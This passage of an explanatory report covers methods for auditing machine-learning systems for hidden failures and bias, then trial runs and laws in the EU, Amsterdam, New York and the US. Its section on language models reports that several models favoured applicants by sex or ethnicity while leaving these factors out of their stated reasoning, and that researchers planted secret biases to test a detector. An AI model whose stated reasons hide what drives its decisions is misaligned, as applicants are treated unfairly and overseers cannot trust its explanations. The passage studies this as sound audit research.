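K-means did badly because it grouped pictures by appearance without considering errors. CB-SLICE clusters only the errors, but it works only with models that first predict named concepts, such as hair colour, and then use these to predict the label. The concepts in this test included the backgrounds, hair colour and make-up that defined the known failures, so the results don't show how well CB-SLICE would find a failure defined by something that nobody had included as a concept.

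Even the best-matching slices included other errors. Across the whole slice, rather than just the top ten pictures, 66% of the celebrities and 76% of the birds belonged to the known failure. Identifying the best match also required knowing the failure in advance. An auditor who didn't know it would have to work out which of up to 20 slices mattered.

The researchers judged the failures that were new to them only by looking at examples, so there is no comparable success rate for these. One slice consisted of land birds that the model misclassified as water birds because it got their size wrong. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset were water birds, so size had become a misleading clue. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't confirm it by changing the data and retraining the model.

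Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, planted three kinds of failure in chest X-ray classifiers, caused by a false link between medical devices and the absence of a collapsed lung, a shortage of side-view pictures of enlarged hearts, and wrong labels. When the program used the images alone, the failing group made up 57% of the top ten pictures for the false link, 62% for the shortage and 67% for the wrong labels. Without any search, the failing groups made up 47%, 30% and 67% of all the model's errors. The search therefore helped greatly with the rare side-view pictures but not with the wrong labels.

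Adding information about how each X-ray was taken raised some of these figures, and the figure for the rare group reached 91% when the program used only that information. But the information included the viewing angle, which defined the failure. The failing group also made up 20% of the test pictures, much more than many real minorities would. In the experiment with wrong labels, every version of the program did better when the failing group's share was raised to 30%, so the method may work poorly for small groups.

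### Hidden groups in real chest X-rays

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) searched for real failures in a model that detects enlarged hearts. They used 223,228 chest X-rays, most of them for training. They fitted a simplified version of Domino on one part of the remaining data and tested the resulting groups on another. This version clusters patients by representation and prediction, without the correct labels, so a hospital could use it to group new patients before they are diagnosed.

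The program found 15 groups, in which the model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92%. Accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across 17 groups based on recorded attributes, such as sex, race and the angle of the X-ray. It differed significantly from accuracy on all other patients in 11 of the 15 discovered groups and 8 of the 17 based on recorded attributes.

The comparison makes the search look somewhat better than it was. In the group with 61% accuracy, the model predicted an enlarged heart for almost everyone, and 61% of them had one. The program formed the groups using the model's predictions, so it may simply have collected patients with high scores. Without this group, the lowest accuracy was 76%, much closer to the 80% for recorded attributes.

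Some of the other groups could still matter to patients. In one that included many heavy men, the model detected only about 10% of enlarged hearts. Another group contained many patients with pacemakers. Retraining the model to do better on that group raised its balanced accuracy for pacemaker patients from 70.0% to 73.2%, but only 200 test pictures had labels for pacemakers, so chance could explain the improvement.

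The researchers also added two marks to the pictures, a bright line and a hospital tag, and made both more common among people with the disease. The program separated all four combinations of marks. An auditor who knew about only one mark would have missed much of the gap in accuracy. This is good evidence that the method can find strong visual clues, though real clues may be much fainter.

The results also depend on the model that supplies the representation. None of the groups found with CLIP had a clear link to lung disease, compared with 4 of 15 for BiomedCLIP, which learned from medical images and text. The search with BiomedCLIP also found a group of older patients but no link with body weight. The gaps in accuracy were similar, so an auditor could get a convincing list of groups from either model, but the two lists would differ.

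### Factors that language models leave out of their reasons

An auditor can also ask a language model to suggest what might affect another model's decisions, and then test each suggestion. Arcuschin and colleagues built a program that does this for hiring, lending and university admissions. It has five stages:

1. It sorts the applications into ten clusters and picks three from each.
2. A language model reads these 30 applications, but not the decisions, and proposes factors that might matter, such as an applicant's sex or tone of writing.
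3. For each factor, the program writes two versions of many applications, one that adds or strengthens the factor and one that removes or weakens it. Another language model discards factors whose versions also differ in other ways.
4. The program submits both versions to the model under test and counts how often the decision changes.
5. It checks whether the model's stated reasoning cites the factor. If it does so in more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed, the program drops the factor.

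The statistical test uses only the applications for which the two versions led to different decisions. If b applicants succeed only with the first version and c only with the second, the test calculates approximately

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Suppose 60 out of 1,000 applications succeed only with a woman's name and 30 only with a man's. Then z is 30 / √90, or about 3.2, and a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 0.16% of the time. That would be convincing evidence if sex were the only factor tested. But if the program tested 50 factors, the Bonferroni correction would require a probability below 0.1%, so the result would not be significant.

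The table shows how many of the seven models had a significant effect that they mostly failed to mention.

| Factor that helped applicants | Hiring | Lending | Admissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Being a woman | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Belonging to an ethnic minority | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Belonging to a minority religion | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Good English | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal writing | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Spanish ability | 1 | 0 | 0 |

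The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Where a factor shows a zero, the program may not have proposed it for that model or may have dropped it because the model cited it, so a zero doesn't mean the factor had no effect. The program dropped religion in lending for the other six models because they cited it. An auditor looking for discrimination would want those six results too, since religion isn't a fair reason to refuse a loan even when the model cites it.

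The effects of sex all favoured women, and those of ethnicity all favoured minorities. The effects of English and formal writing could work in the opposite direction by putting recent immigrants and dialect speakers at a disadvantage.

To test the program's reliability, the researchers secretly instructed one model to favour or penalise certain applicants. The program detected 34 of 40 hidden biases (85%) and identified the direction correctly each time. It also correctly dropped all 40 biases that the model was told to state openly. It missed the other six hidden biases because it mistook ordinary financial reasoning for a mention of the factor. The test therefore supports the program's later stages but provides little evidence about how often the first two stages would miss an important factor.

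Repeating the search gave fairly consistent results. In five runs on loans with one model, the program found an effect of sex every time and an effect of English four times. But the hiring test covered only software engineering, and the loan and university applications were synthetic. Real applicants may have characteristics that rarely or never appear in such data.

### Missing features, small groups and skewed samples

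A search can find a group only if the group's members resemble each other in the data being searched. Suppose a letting company turns away everyone who uses a wheelchair, but the auditor's table contains only income, age and district. If wheelchair users are spread evenly across these features, every cluster will have about the same refusal rate. Pictures and text contain more information than a short table, but the model's representation of them may leave out what distinguishes the group.

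Minimum cluster sizes can also hide small groups. In the Dutch audit, the researchers tried minimums from 5,000 to 30,000 students. Even at 5,000, a group with less than about 3% of the students couldn't have formed its own cluster. If DUO had rated all 2,000 members of some group high risk, and they were in a cluster with 18,000 other students of whom 10% were rated high risk, the cluster's overall rate would have been 19%. That is close to the average for all students, so the cluster would have looked normal.

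Lowering the minimum cluster size also makes gaps harder to confirm, because it allows more clusters, and each then has to pass a stricter test with fewer people. If the auditor sets aside 20% of the data for the test, a group of 100 has only about 20 members in it, which is enough to confirm only a very large gap.

The audit data may also have the same sampling bias as the training data. If the letting company refused everyone from district D and accepted everyone else, a search of the credit file would find a gap of 29 percentage points in wrong decisions between D and elsewhere, when the true gap in the town is 80.

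*GH-ESD* (2025), which describes another method of slice discovery, acknowledges that such searches depend on the coverage and bias of the test data. It suggests combining the searches with human knowledge of the field. A doctor or housing adviser might name a group that is almost absent from the data, and the auditor could then collect records on it.

### Deciding what a cluster means

People must also work out who is in a cluster and whether their treatment is unfair. The Dutch search found vocational students who lived near their parents, but the link with migration background came from Statistics Netherlands figures. Without such figures, an auditor could ask a random sample of the cluster's members about their background, though some might not answer. Holstege and colleagues therefore describe their tool as a starting point for experts that can't establish unlawful discrimination by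 itself.

The same factor may be acceptable in one decision and unfair in another. Good English may matter for a job that involves writing reports, but it is a poor reason to approve a loan. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect on decisions and leave it to the user to judge whether the effect is wrong.

Sometimes nobody can explain a group. Bissoto and colleagues had more than 80 recorded factors to compare, but still put "unknown" in their descriptions of 7 of the 15 groups. BiLRP might show which parts of two X-rays make them similar, but a doctor would still have to interpret the result. The researchers argue that even before anyone finds the cause, a hospital can send new patients who fall into a badly served group to a specialist instead of relying on the model.

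## Trial runs and legal duties before deployment

A trial run scores the people who actually apply, including any who are missing from the stored records, so it can reveal problems that a search of those records would miss. European law allows such trials and will require checks on the data behind some systems, while American federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing unintended discrimination.

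### Silent trials and limited pilots

In a silent trial, a system scores real cases as they arrive, but the people deciding those cases don't see the scores. The organisation later compares the scores with what happened. Suppose the letting company runs its tenant score this way for a year while its agents choose tenants as before. If the company had followed the score, it would have refused everyone from district D. If the agents accept 100 typical applicants from D, about 10 will have an unpaid bill, rather than the 53 expected from the credit file.

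A silent trial also shows how many people the system would flag at the chosen threshold, and whether live records arrive late or with blank fields. But it can't show how staff would respond to the scores, or what would have happened to people the existing process turns away.

In a limited pilot, the system affects real decisions for a short time or in one office. This shows whether staff trust the scores too much, or overrule them more often for some groups than for others. Because a pilot can harm people, those affected need a way to appeal. The organisation should also send a random share of cases through the old process for comparison.

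### How Amsterdam trained and tested Smart Check

Amsterdam used both kinds of trial for Smart Check, a system meant to identify welfare applications that needed investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more errors per investigation and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Journalists examined the project in 2025, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the methods and results.

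Smart Check was a supervised system that learned from past investigations, which staff had labelled as worthwhile or not. The city admitted that these labels were partly subjective. The model used 15 features, which did not include an applicant's sex or ethnic background, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. An investigator could then ask for bank statements, call the applicant to a meeting or visit their home.

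The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts investigated the flagged applications again with no consequences for the applicants, much like in a silent trial. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the city's caseworkers were, although the caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men.

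Whether the model looked unfair to non-Dutch applicants depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

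Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures and better on the last. The city chose to equalise the second, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The measures are linked:

share wrongly flagged = share flagged × share of flags that are wrong
share wrongly flagged = share not worth investigating × share of those people wrongly flagged

If two groups had equal flag rates and equally reliable flags, the same share of each would be wrongly flagged. Innocent people would then face a higher risk of being flagged in the group with a smaller share of innocent people. A model that makes false accusations therefore can't equalise all four measures unless the groups have the same rate of real problems. Lighthouse Reports claims that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another, but a bad enough model could improve on several at once.

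A trial also has to be large enough. The city would need about 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one between 13.7% and 17.7%.

### What reweighting changed and what the pilot found

The city tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data. Suppose past investigations were worthwhile for 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western ones. Reweighting gives each of those 60 a weight of 0.83 and each of those 40 a weight of 1.25. The remaining 40 non-Western applicants get 1.25 and the remaining 60 Western applicants get 0.83, which makes the weighted rate 50% in both groups. Unlike importance weighting, this removes the link between nationality and the label whether or not the link is real.

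On the earlier applications, reweighting almost closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants in the share wrongly flagged. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, as did the gap in false alarms between full-time parents and other applicants.

From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. The bias mostly reversed. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Using the model led to more investigations, but these were hardly more likely to find a problem than caseworkers' investigations had been. The city shelved the project in late November 2023 because the model was neither fair nor effective.

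The training data probably explain some of the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Suppose the training rate was 50% and the true rate was 7%. Selecting cases this way would multiply the odds of a real problem by 93 / 7, or about 13. A score of 0.56 would then mean a 56% chance of a real problem in the training data but only about a 9% chance among applicants. This calculation assumes that the scores work as probabilities and that only the outcome affected selection, but it shows how a threshold that seems strict can flag far too many people.

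Raising the threshold could have fixed this. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected for the people who applied in 2023, and three months of applications may have been too few to rule out chance. Because the model had completely replaced the old process, the city also couldn't compare the two on the same applicants.

### What the EU AI Act requires of data

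Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. They must also suit the people and setting the system is intended for. Developers must identify gaps in the data and look for biases that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, then take steps against those biases.

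These duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on July 8, moved the start to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The requirements for representative data and bias checks did not change.

A system already in use before the relevant date will be covered only if its design later changes significantly. A company that deploys a biased hiring tool in 2027 could therefore leave it unchanged without meeting Article 10, though discrimination law would still apply. Public authorities' high-risk systems must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change.

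The Act lets developers test high-risk systems in real conditions, under a testing plan, before selling them. It doesn't require a silent trial, so a developer could use test data from the same skewed source as the training data and still argue that the data are representative enough.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

European data-protection law treats ethnicity as sensitive data, which makes it harder for an auditor to compare ethnic groups. The same strict rules cover religion, health, political opinions and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The AI Act originally made an exception for developers of high-risk systems who needed such data to detect and correct bias.

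In July 2026, the European Union replaced that exception with a new Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI systems and models. A company could therefore use ethnicity data to check an image model or a customer clustering program that isn't high-risk. The article permits such checks but does not require them.

The conditions are strict:

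- Using the data must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must not be good enough.
- The organisation must protect the data, limit who can see them and record why it needed them.
- Other parties may not receive or access the data.
- The organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.

Data-protection authorities argued for tight limits in January 2026, according to the National Law Review. The limits protect people from misuse of their data but may make independent audits harder. In Amsterdam, the law prevented the city from giving journalists individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and returned only totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results.

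The requirement to try other data first may encourage label-free audits. One such audit, of the Dutch student-grant checks, used official statistics instead of data on individual students' backgrounds.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* has applied since July 2023 to tools that score, classify or recommend job candidates and that substantially assist or replace human judgement. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers that use these tools must get an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool.

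The audit compares selection rates, or rates of scoring above the median, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. It doesn't cover age, disability or religion. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) notes that auditors can leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and that employers don't have to act on the results. A small group could therefore do very badly without appearing in the published audit. Audits that pool data from several employers can also hide gaps at individual jobs, as the Stanford hiring-audit study showed.

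The evidence on compliance is poor. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one. Because these violations were only possible ones, they don't establish how many employers broke the law.

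The city had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or publish an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). An employer that ignored the law was thus harder to catch than one that published a flawed audit. The city agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

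### Disparate impact in the United States

American law still allows some claims over unintended discrimination, but the federal government has largely stopped bringing them. According to Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act still covers disparate impact at work. Even if an employer shows that business necessity justifies a practice, a worker can win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

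Federal agencies can't repeal this law, but they can choose not to enforce it. In September 2025, the EEOC told its investigators to close all pending disparate-impact charges, according to Dorsey & Whitney (2025). In its agenda, the EEOC projected that it would issue a final rule in November 2026 withdrawing the interpretive parts of its hiring guidelines, effective January 2027, according to Ogletree Deakins.

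Other agencies have also retreated from disparate-impact liability. In December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) removed it from its rules for programmes that receive federal money, and the departments of the Interior, Transportation, Agriculture and Labor followed between May and July 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted a similar rule for lending in April. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

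The data needed to notice unequal results may also disappear. Olson and Savage (2026) report in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July to propose ending the workforce reports that large employers have filed since 1966. The agency's chair argued that the reports could encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify. Former Democratic commissioners replied that the agency needs the data to uncover discrimination.

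Agencies may still use unequal results as evidence of intentional discrimination, but this does little to address patterns nobody knew about. It may also discourage employers from looking for such patterns, since an unfavourable analysis could become evidence against them. Ogletree Deakins advises employers to have lawyers direct these analyses so that the results can stay confidential, which would also keep the results from job applicants and researchers.

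State laws on AI are diverging. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment and required employers to give notice when they use AI (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The law covers discriminatory effects as well as intent, and it forbids using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups.

In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act, which was due to take effect the following month, with a weaker law. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also drops annual impact assessments, but ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that companies must still keep records and disclose their use of automated systems in important decisions, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The law is due to take effect on January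 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a legal challenge by x.AI could delay it.

### Purchased models and clustering steps

None of these laws is mainly about unsupervised learning, so how they apply to it depends on its role in a system. Suppose a recruitment company downloads a free model that turns CVs into representations, clusters the candidates and sells employers a ranking based on the clusters.

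In the EU, the ranking system would normally count as high-risk. Article 10 applies to training data whether or not it is labelled, so the CVs used for clustering would have to be sufficiently representative. It is less clear whether the company must also show this for the text used to train the downloaded model. Suppliers of components generally have to agree in writing to provide the information and technical access that the company needs to comply, but this duty does not cover free, open-source components other than general-purpose models. If the downloaded model is free, open-source and specialised, the company might therefore have no right to learn how its developers chose the text.

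The Act also exempts some systems that only prepare for a later decision, but not those that profile people, as a system that clusters job candidates probably would. The data duties may not apply to a bank's anomaly detector, because the high-risk category for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

New York's audit would test the final ranking if employers relied on it enough for the law to apply. The law might not apply if the clusters only gave a recruiter ideas. The audit could reveal a racial gap caused by the downloaded model without anyone inspecting that model, but it would miss a bias against older applicants.

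Under Title VII, an employer can also be liable for discriminatory results, whatever kind of learning produced them. A worker normally has to identify the practice that caused the disparity. But if the worker shows that the effects of the representation, the clustering step and the ranking can't be separated, a court may treat the whole process as one practice.

In Colorado, developers and employers can't use contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination claims, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Employers therefore have a reason to ask about a model they buy, even though the law no longer requires an impact assessment.

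### The case for and against stricter duties

Amsterdam provides the strongest evidence for mandatory trials, because a city that skipped the live pilot could have used the reweighted model for years. New York's experience suggests that a legal duty also needs inspectors who look for employers that disclose nothing.

Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to begin earlier, by asking who chose a system's goal and what alternatives they considered. Otherwise an audit can make a bad policy look fair, which they call "bias laundering". They propose that contracts for public systems guarantee access to documentation, records of changes and independent testing, and that affected people have a say before deployment. They would add these requirements to existing reviews rather than create a new agency. For a clustering program with no stated goal, reviewers would have to ask who chose the features and who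 decided what counts as similar.

Opponents argue that such duties cost too much. Colorado dropped its impact assessments after critics said they would stifle innovation. The European Union justified its delay partly by a heavier compliance burden than expected, but it blamed that burden on late technical standards and national preparations, which are a better reason to postpone the duties than to abandon them. Amsterdam invested "a vast amount of time and money", according to the Pulitzer Center, and ended up with no usable system. A small council could hardly afford to do the same. But failing to vet a system can be expensive too, as the €80 million compensation scheme for the Dutch student-grant checks shows.

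The objection about box-ticking is more persuasive. An employer in New York can publish a poor result, change nothing and still comply with the audit law. A developer could describe its training data at length without testing the system on the people it will affect. For decisions that can deprive someone of a job, a home or a benefit, a silent trial with published results for each group would be more useful than extra paperwork. A rule requiring such trials would also have to specify what happens when the results are bad.
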